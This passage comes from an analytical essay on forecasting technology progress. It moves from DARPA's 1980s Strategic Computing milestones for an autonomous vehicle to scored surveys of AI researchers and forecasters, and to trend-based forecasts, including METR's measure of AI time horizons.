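The plan lists milestones by fiscal year. The vision milestones included "Recognize and Match Landmarks with Maps in Simple Terrain" for 1988 and "Perform Reconnaissance in a Dynamically Changing Environment" for 1992. The 1992 speech milestone was "Recognition of Sentences, Independent of Speakers", with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, ordinary grammar and some background noise. Anyone can count the words a speech system recognizes, but two people could easily disagree about whether terrain is simple or whether a vehicle has performed reconnaissance.

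The vehicle's dates were targets, and its researchers thought they were too early. Clinton Kelly, who ran the applications, asked computer vision experts what schedule was reasonable. He found their answers too conservative and, by his own account, "sort of added twenty percent". They objected, and he settled for a schedule that they still considered too hard, although he thought it was too easy. Kelly wanted the pressure because he thought ambitious demonstrations would force the researchers working on the components to deliver.

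### The vehicle's demonstrations

In August 1984 DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the vehicle, an eight-wheeled box about nine feet wide and ten feet high. It steered by video camera and, later, a laser scanner. The table compares the speeds it achieved with the planned speeds given in the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002).

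| | Planned speed (km/h) | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| On road, 1985 | 10 | 3.5 on average over 1 km in May |
| On road, 1986 | – | 10 over 4 km |
| On road, 1987 | – | 14 on average, 20 at most |
| Off road, 1987 | 5 | 3.5 to 5 |
| Off road, 1989 | 10 | Cancelled |
| On road, 1990 | 80 | Cancelled |

The vehicle was not far behind schedule when DARPA dropped it. In November 1985 it passed a test that required 10 km/h on straight stretches of road. But these results are weak evidence of how close DARPA was to a vehicle that could scout unfamiliar country, because the engineers fitted their software to each demonstration. Shadows, tracked-in dirt and low sun glinting off pebbles in the tarmac caused errors in the vision system. Researchers at the University of Maryland wrote four successive road-following programs. One assumed the road was perfectly flat, another failed on curves, and the one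 that handled both hills and curves ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

The vehicle was the first to drive itself off-road using its own sensors. The National Research Council notes that the vehicle's engineers chose routes without obstacles too small for it to detect, and that it completed about three-quarters of its runs. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h.

In November 1987, the day after a successful demonstration, DARPA officials and outside researchers met to review the project. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, criticized it as "too much demo-driven" and said that Martin Marietta spent much of its effort shopping for existing techniques. DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and kept the vehicle for other researchers to experiment with, but few did, and DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988. The army had shown little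 interest, and keeping the vehicle available cost $3–4 million a year, so the cancellation does not prove that the later targets were out of reach.

Other groups reached the planned road speed at about the planned time. By 1989 a team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had driven a vehicle at 100 km/h on the autobahn by tracking the edges of the road. In 1991 Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN passed 80 km/h using a neural network, a program that learns from examples, in this case examples of a person driving. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA's programme had discounted neural networks. As with lithography, engineers came close to the planned date using a method the planners had not chosen. But the Munich vehicle could not detect obstacles, and neither system could scout across country, so road speed was a poor measure of progress towards the vehicle DARPA wanted.

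### Which components arrived

The next table compares some of DARPA's component goals with the results that Roland and Shiman report. The figure for the vehicle's computers comes from the National Research Council.

| Component | Goal in 1983 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 10,000 words, any speaker, by 1992 | Met |
| Language | Understanding paragraphs by 1988, conversing about plans by 1990 | Ahead of the milestones on vocabulary and errors |
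| Vision | Reconnaissance by 1992 | Goal dropped in 1987 |
| Expert systems | 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second | No general-purpose system on this scale |
| Fastest computers | A trillion operations a second | Reached eventually, partly through a wider government programme |
| Computers on the vehicle | At least 10 billion instructions a second | About 100 million in 1989 |

DARPA stopped funding speech recognition in 1976 because it looked so unpromising. A few years later, researchers found that speech sounds were easier to analyse than they had thought. They combined statistical models of those sounds with statistics on which words tend to follow each other, so a program could tell "turn right" from "turn write". Faster computers helped because the methods already worked and needed more calculation.

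Vision had seemed about as promising in 1983, but the sources disagree about what went wrong. Roland and Shiman blame the algorithms. They say that computers could process the images but nobody knew how to make them interpret what they saw, and that vision gained less from extra computing power than any other part of AI in the programme. The National Research Council points out that road-following speeds rose about 10,000-fold between 1980 and 1989, in line with computing power. Both accounts may be partly right. Even in 1989 the vehicle had at most about a hundredth of the computing power that the planners thought it needed, so DARPA did not really test whether more would have been enough. But ALVINN's jump in speed came from a new method, which suggests that computing power was not the only obstacle.

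### Joining the parts

DARPA's planners knew that the components would have to be combined, so they scheduled common standards and a late phase for building composite machines. But according to Roland and Shiman, the plan did not explain how research would move from the laboratories into the applications, because nobody yet knew how to do that. The planners had therefore scheduled a hard step, integration, without a method for doing it. In the fault-tree experiments, by contrast, people overlooked causes that they could not see.

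The order of the contracts made integration harder. Martin Marietta had to give its first demonstration in May 1985, but some of the groups that were supposed to supply its vision software signed contracts only that August, and others in 1986. The company bought off-the-shelf equipment and avoided experimental software, which might have failed in public. The contractors also disagreed about where vision ended and reasoning began. A company working on the reasoning software wanted that software to control the whole vehicle and hold all the map data, while Carnegie Mellon wanted to divide these functions among several programs.

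In 1985 Ronald Ohlander, who had managed DARPA's AI research, proposed that in each field one contractor should assemble the parts made by the others. DARPA adopted the idea informally and gave Carnegie Mellon the job for vision. Researchers there found that software from other laboratories was hard to combine with their own and often failed outdoors, so they wrote what they needed themselves. Very little of what the other groups produced ended up in a working vehicle.

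DARPA also paid two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to build general-purpose expert-system tools that would combine several techniques, such as reasoning with uncertain information and explaining conclusions. Many of the techniques improved. But after IntelliCorp's research leader left in 1987, its researchers each worked on their own part and nobody made the parts work together. Teknowledge finished a tool that was useful for prototypes but could not produce a version that would run in DARPA's applications.

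The pilot's associate is a clearer example of the failure of integration than the vehicle, which people often cite. Speech recognition met its milestones and went into the associate, which also produced other useful components, but DARPA cancelled the project before it became the assistant described in 1983. In the vehicle's case, computer vision missed its own goals, so the vehicle would have lacked a component it needed even with perfect integration.

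Integration proved possible in battle management, where conditions were easier. Engineers installed early versions of the software near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, fed them the same data the headquarters received, and improved them step by step as navy officers tried them out. Roland and Shiman consider this the most successful of the original applications, although the navy got two useful expert systems when the shore programme alone had planned five. The software also had an easier task than the vehicle's, since it worked mostly with data about ships and plans and did not have to interpret a landscape.

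### Was it a failure?

Opinions on the programme depend partly on whether people judge the forecast or the research. Stefik's *Strategic computing at DARPA* (1985), written before most of the results were available, called it "flawed by overscheduling perhaps and problems of definition, but basically sound". The vehicle's history supports the complaint about overscheduling, because frequent demonstrations left its engineers little time to try new components.

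Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme "failed for want of connection". They contrast it with the Apollo spacecraft, whose engineers had all the components in hand or within reach, so that managers could direct extra money at whatever fell behind. DARPA's components still had to be invented, and the historians doubt that any plan could have arranged in advance for them to fit together. They also think the money was probably spent as effectively as in any government research programme. (DARPA commissioned their history but later withdrew its funding, and they never got full access to its records.)

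*Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that it would be "misleading to label the undertaking a failure", because there are few ways to measure a programme with such varied and changing aims. That is a reasonable judgement of the research, but the 1983 plan included dated milestones, which we can check. Supporters also point to DART, software for planning military transport. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that it was so useful in the 1991 Gulf War that it justified everything the programme had spent on AI. Even if that is true, DARPA added DART later, so its success does not support the 1983 forecast.

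Another review, Gwern's *ARPA and SCI*, suggests that many of the goals were attempted too early. This explanation fits vision well, but forecasters would have struggled to apply it in 1983, when speech had the worse record and vision seemed close to a breakthrough.

Poor management is the main rival explanation. Most of the programme's founders had left DARPA by the end of 1985, and budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in late 1987, did not believe that anyone could coordinate the development of a technology as complex as machine intelligence, and he withdrew support from struggling areas. DARPA therefore never carried out the plan as written. Better management might have connected more of the components, but it probably would not have solved the problems with computer vision. Carnegie Mellon kept working on autonomous driving after DARPA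 cancelled the vehicle, and in 1991 its researchers still found that no single vision system could handle every kind of road.

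## Dated AI milestones from researchers and forecasters, 2016 to 2026

DARPA's dates were targets, and the researchers who had to meet them thought the dates were too early. Since 2016, several groups have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters when they expect AI to reach particular milestones and how confident they are. Nobody's budget depends on the answers, so we can score them as forecasts.

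### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2016, 352 of them responded, followed by 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a fourth survey, from 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 took part. The project paid respondents and kept its invitation vague, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not dominate.

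The 2016 survey listed 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems, and the 2023 survey listed 39. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could get an AI to do it within a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. This is harder to check than the ITRS rule of 10,000 chips a month, because a lab may never try a task it could do.

Each respondent in 2023 received four of the tasks. Half named the years by which they thought a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, while the other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The headline date for a milestone is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should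 we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the fitting and averaging involve judgement calls, so the headline dates partly reflect the analysts' choices.

The surveys did not ask which tasks depend on which others or how anyone would achieve them, so they test whether researchers can predict when milestones will be reached, but not whether they can identify the steps in between.

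### Scoring the 2016 answers

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked the survey's 32 tasks against what AI could do by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a task as feasible if a lab could build a system to do it within a year, so he used the median respondent's probabilities for five and a half years after the survey. By his count, ten tasks had become feasible, and the respondents had expected about nine.

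Levermore gives the respondents a Brier score of 0.21. If they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, the score would have been 0.26, and if they had expected every task to come sooner by the same factor, it would have been 0.29. A second copy of his post gives 0.19, but applying his method to his published table of answers gives 0.21.

He cautions that he could count only what labs had made public, and that some of his verdicts were subjective enough that he thought the number of feasible tasks could be anywhere from 7 to 15. He also rounded each probability down to the nearest one the respondents had stated. If a task had a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten, he used 10%, although the respondents' figure for five and a half years would have been higher. Interpolating linearly between the stated points instead makes little difference, giving a score of 0.22.

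A score of 0.21 is also less impressive than it looks, because someone who gave every task the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22. The respondents were good at judging how many tasks AI would master, but their opinions about which ones barely improved their score. They did have some idea which tasks AI would master sooner, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. But confident mistakes cancelled most of the benefit. For example, the median respondent gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds within six years, and it had not done so.

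### Tasks that AI had already done

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander was at first impressed by the 2016 answers and judged their overall pace "just right". He changed his mind after comparing them with the answers AI Impacts got when it asked about the same tasks again in 2022. The table gives some of his examples.

| Task | Median date in 2016 | Median date in 2022 | Achieved |
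|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
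| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

The 2022 respondents expected AI to take three to five years to do the first three tasks, although it had already done them. In 2019 a program called Pluribus had beaten human poker players, including a World Series champion. Alexander considered whether respondents had been confused by questions about things AI had already done. To check, he looked at five tasks that, according to his judges, AI first managed with ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed. The respondents had expected these to take four to ten years. By his count, AI had done nine tasks by early 2023, all earlier than the 2022 medians. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance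 of being done that early.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as five years for something fairly hard, and give the same distance whenever someone asks. If so, the dates should slip by six years between surveys held six years apart. The median slip was three years, about halfway between that and no slip. The ITRS dates for EUV lithography slipped in a similar way, but the committee had a reason for each delay, because engineers kept extending the older methods. AI was improving quickly between 2016 and 2022, so there was no obvious reason for most of the dates to move later.

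The respondents may have read the tasks more strictly than Alexander's judges did. Reasonable people disagree about these milestones; Levermore, for example, did not think AI could write a good history essay in February 2023, while Alexander dated that achievement to the same year. A strict reading might explain two or three of the misses, but it would have to explain nearly all nine for the 2022 forecasts to count as accurate.

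### Every task or every occupation

The surveys also asked about the final goal in two ways. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asked when they would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues give these dates for a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
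|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

In all three surveys, the date for machines doing every occupation was more than 60 years later than the date for machines doing every task. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, the occupation date should be no later than the task date, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

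Before respondents in 2023 dated the automation of every occupation, they dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. They had therefore just been thinking about the most difficult cases when they answered the question about every occupation. This fits the finding behind support theory that naming specific obstacles to an event makes it seem less likely. The occupations they named as among the last were most often in computing and mathematics, ahead of science and health care, although AI has since made some of its fastest progress in mathematics.

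*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, treats the gap as a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed the answer. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would actually replace workers, although the question asked only whether they could. AI Impacts could separate these explanations by asking some people the occupation question without the examples. If they still answered 2116, the examples would not explain the gap.

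Smaller changes to the question also changed the forecast date. The next table shows how far away a 50% chance of human-level AI seemed in 2023 under each method.

| Method | Years away |
|---|---|
| Every task; respondents name the year | 17 |
| Extrapolation from past progress in respondents' own fields | 19 |
| Every task; both types of question combined | 24 |
| Every task; respondents give the chance for set years | 34 |
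| Every occupation | 93 |

Asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the predicted wait, and asking about occupations instead of tasks nearly quadrupled it. The only method that used a rate of progress gave an estimate close to the direct answers about tasks.

The list of tasks also contained a smaller inconsistency. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem. That is three years after the survey's date for machines that outperform people at everything. The two dates do not strictly contradict each other, because people cannot solve such problems on demand either. But respondents would probably have noticed the tension if they had worked out the date for every task from the dates for individual tasks. Different people answered different questions, and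 nobody had to reconcile the answers, whereas the chip roadmap's working groups had to meet and argue about conflicts between their tables.

### One year ahead: benchmarks and revenue

Forecasts for a single year are easier to score. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict various results for the end of that year. Most had some experience working on or studying AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The research group Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

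| Benchmark | At time of forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Forecast gain as share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
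| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The respondents as a group forecast accurately partly because many of them answered after this surprisingly large jump. Among forecasts made before the announcement, the median for the end of 2025 was already too low by the end of 2024, according to the LessWrong post *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*.

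The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some forecasters expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because they might suggest that the companies' models could carry out cyberattacks. Forecasting results on a public benchmark requires predicting both what a model can do and whether anyone will report it.

The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025, but they reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on outdated numbers for OpenAI, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Even from the correct starting figure, the 3.4-fold growth they expected over the year would have produced only about $22 billion, because revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did better on benchmarks partly because they had more data to extrapolate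 from.

Forecasters in the survey also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the cybersecurity risk from its models, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to judge the forecasters. Nobody could score a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category during the year. ITRS tables had the same problem when a requirement disappeared between editions.

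### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's announcement of *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

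They differed more on AI. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that happened, while the experts had given 24.6%. If every forecast had matched those averages, the Brier scores on these events would have been about 0.82 and 0.57, far worse than answering 50% each time. But this comparison favours whoever expected more progress, because it leaves out the advances that didn't happen, for which high probabilities would have worsened a forecaster's score.

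AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites data from the forecasting website Metaculus that compares its users' forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar events happened before. The users beat the formula by 1.25 points across 1,373 questions of all kinds, but by 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. The AI questions may also have been more difficult than the others.

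Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A single median date leaves out both. The paper also notes that nearly all of the panel's forecasts predict far less progress than the leaders of AI companies do when they describe superintelligence as imminent.

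In October 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared these groups' predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks it would have worked well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

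Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, reports that his own benchmark forecasts were higher than most. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had scored 53% by the end of 2025. In April 2026, AI also reached the time horizon that most panellists had expected for the end of that year.

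The FrontierMath result is odd because the AI Digest group had made a better forecast months earlier. It expected 40% by the end of 2025, while most LEAP members expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. Todd says he erred because he expected progress, which had sped up in 2024, to fall partway back to its older rate. He also hadn't appreciated that on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

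Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. The AI 2027 scenario also underestimated revenue, although *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the scenario's other quantitative predictions were running ahead of reality. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out to be too high.

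Todd's ranking covers a period of unusually fast AI progress, when people who always expect fast progress will look like the best forecasters. Company leaders also have some control over what they predict, as chipmakers did, because they decide what to build and when to release it. Their remarks are rarely precise enough for a Brier score. The ranking is better evidence that the other groups underestimated progress than that company leaders are well calibrated. Most forecasters did correctly expect that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

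### From near dates to distant ones

People mainly want forecasts of distant events, such as AI that can do every job, but they can check only short-range forecasts. Levermore warned that accuracy over five years might be a poor predictor of accuracy over 40, and he had found no evidence either way.

In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal by 2066, and the 2022 respondents moved the date to 2037. In December 2024, according to Todd, the median researcher in the fourth AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The 2016 forecast was therefore about 40 years too late, and the 2024 forecast, then less than two years old, was about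 28 years too late.

LEAP's experts did somewhat better in 2025. They gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. The 2016 respondents had not ruled out success either, giving journal-quality theorems a 10% chance by 2026. They judged the overall number of near-term tasks almost perfectly, but their median date for mathematics was decades too late.

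Respondents to the 2022 survey predicted the next few years much less accurately than respondents to the 2016 survey, even though both groups came from the same conferences and answered the same questions. Few people took part in both surveys, so the difference mostly reflects what the field believed at each time.

Forecasters who disagree most about long-run AI progress are often about equally accurate in the short run. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that the most advanced AI is decades away, disagree in this way about the steps between a high score and an AI that can do the work.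 Benchmark forecasts don't test those steps. Similarly, the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament were about equally accurate overall, but their median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were 0.38% and 3%, respectively.

Distant forecasts can also be shown to be too late sooner than they can be shown to be too early. If a milestone forecast for 2066 has already been reached in 2026, we know the forecast was too late, but nobody could show that it was too early until 2066. The distant forecasts that can be scored so far are therefore mostly ones that were too late, so they are not a fair sample of the rest.

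Ten years after the first survey, 28 of its 32 median dates have passed, so a new scoring would be much more informative than Levermore's. LEAP can also show whether dates keep slipping, because it surveys the same panel repeatedly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes LEAP's first repeated question, which was about AI's effect on society by 2040.

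## Forecasting from a single trend line, in chips and in AI

Trend extrapolation uses no milestones. It would have forecast the size of chip features slightly better than the 1992 roadmap did, but it would have failed for clock speeds. Forecasters who extrapolate a trend therefore need to know how large their error is likely to be, and they can estimate it from the records of other technologies.

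### Progress as a random walk with drift

The costs of many technologies fall by a roughly steady percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model this as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, changes by a fixed amount, the drift *μ*, plus a random shock *n*:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Shocks accumulate because each year starts from the previous year's cost, so a shortage that raises prices one year also raises the next forecast. The more common method fits a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and treats every deviation as temporary, which makes distant forecasts look more certain than they are.

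Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and forecasts *τ* years ahead. Measured in units of *K*², the estimated variance of the yearly shocks, the expected squared error is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term in the second bracket comes from future shocks, which add error even if the drift is known exactly. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the drift and repeating that mistake every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that point, the misjudged drift adds more error than the shocks do.

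Farmer and Lafond apply the model to solar panels. In 2013 solar modules cost $0.82 per watt, and the price had fallen by about 10% a year over the previous 33 years (*μ* = −0.10, *K* = 0.15). The central forecast for 2030 is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17), or 15 cents. The expected squared error is 32/30 × (17 + 17²/33) = 27.5 in units of *K*², so the typical error is √27.5 × 0.15 = 0.79 on the logarithmic scale. This is a factor of 2.2 in either direction, which gives a range from 7 to 33 cents.

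To test the model, Farmer and Lafond forecast later costs from each past year, using only the five yearly changes before it. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies including transistors, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. Errors grew with distance into the future much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for this widens the solar range to between 5 and 42 cents and gives about a 5% chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

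The test somewhat favored the method. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the year-to-year correlation to match the errors they observed, so the predicted and observed errors are similar in overall size partly by construction. They also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past would not have known which ones to drop. The results are good evidence that trends persist among technologies that keep improving, but weaker evidence that a given technology will keep improving.

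### Time, production or expert opinion

The main alternative to extrapolating a trend over time is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) cites Ford's Model T as a product that followed it well. Wright's law often gives the same forecast as a generalized Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage over each fixed period of time. For example, if each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, and production doubles every two years, then the cost falls by 20% every two years. The forecasts differ when production growth speeds up or slows down.

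In 2013 Nagy and colleagues compared the two laws on nearly the same data that Farmer and Lafond later used. Their abstract, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), reports that Wright's law "produces the best forecasts, but Moore's law is not far behind". The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5% for each additional year of forecasting, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law gives a large error, the other usually does too, and in the same direction, so using both provides little protection if the trend breaks.

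Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested such models against experts by comparing forecasts from various past years with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges were more likely to include those costs. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, although experts had been less accurate in the past.

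Both groups underestimated progress in almost all six technologies. Forecasts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, experts' cost forecasts for American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Models also need past data. Experts are often the only source for an emerging technology, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

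### How METR measures a time horizon

AI's closest equivalent to Moore's law comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, and the AI typically finishes much faster.

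METR used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks, it used researchers' estimates instead.

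Each AI then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its success rates:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* measures how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 12 hours and *β* at 0.6, roughly the values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the chance of success is 82% on a one-hour task, 66% on a four-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task.

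Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days, or seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Progress also seemed to be speeding up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the blogger ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

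In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the measure, with about 230 tasks, and put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure again, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

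| Model | Result published | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week | – |

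### How the early extrapolations held up

Kwa and colleagues extended their line to a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, and reached it in mid-2029. On the same line, AI would have had a horizon of about seven hours in November 2026. The figure METR published that month, about 40 hours, was almost six times as long and put AI roughly 17 months ahead of the line. (The task set had changed in the meantime, so the comparison is approximate.)

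They had also fitted a line to models from 2024 and 2025 alone, which brought the month-long horizon forward to 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in this line because it rested on only seven models, but so far it has been much more accurate. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it will reach a month (167 hours) in mid-2027.

Others who allowed for some acceleration still expected too little of it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The AI 2027 forecasters, who use the time horizon to predict when programming will be automated, also revised their estimates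 toward faster growth. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

A forecaster extending a trend has to decide how much past data to use. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, forecasts improved with every extra year of data, up to the maximum of 16 years they tried. For AI time horizons, however, the shortest record has given the best forecast. Kwa and colleagues also used the straight-line method that treats deviations as temporary. Their 80% interval for when AI would reach a month-long horizon was only about two years wide, but they warned that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend, which the interval left out.

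### Which tasks METR chose

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. AI companies train their models extensively on problems like these, so the models may do better on them than on ordinary work. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

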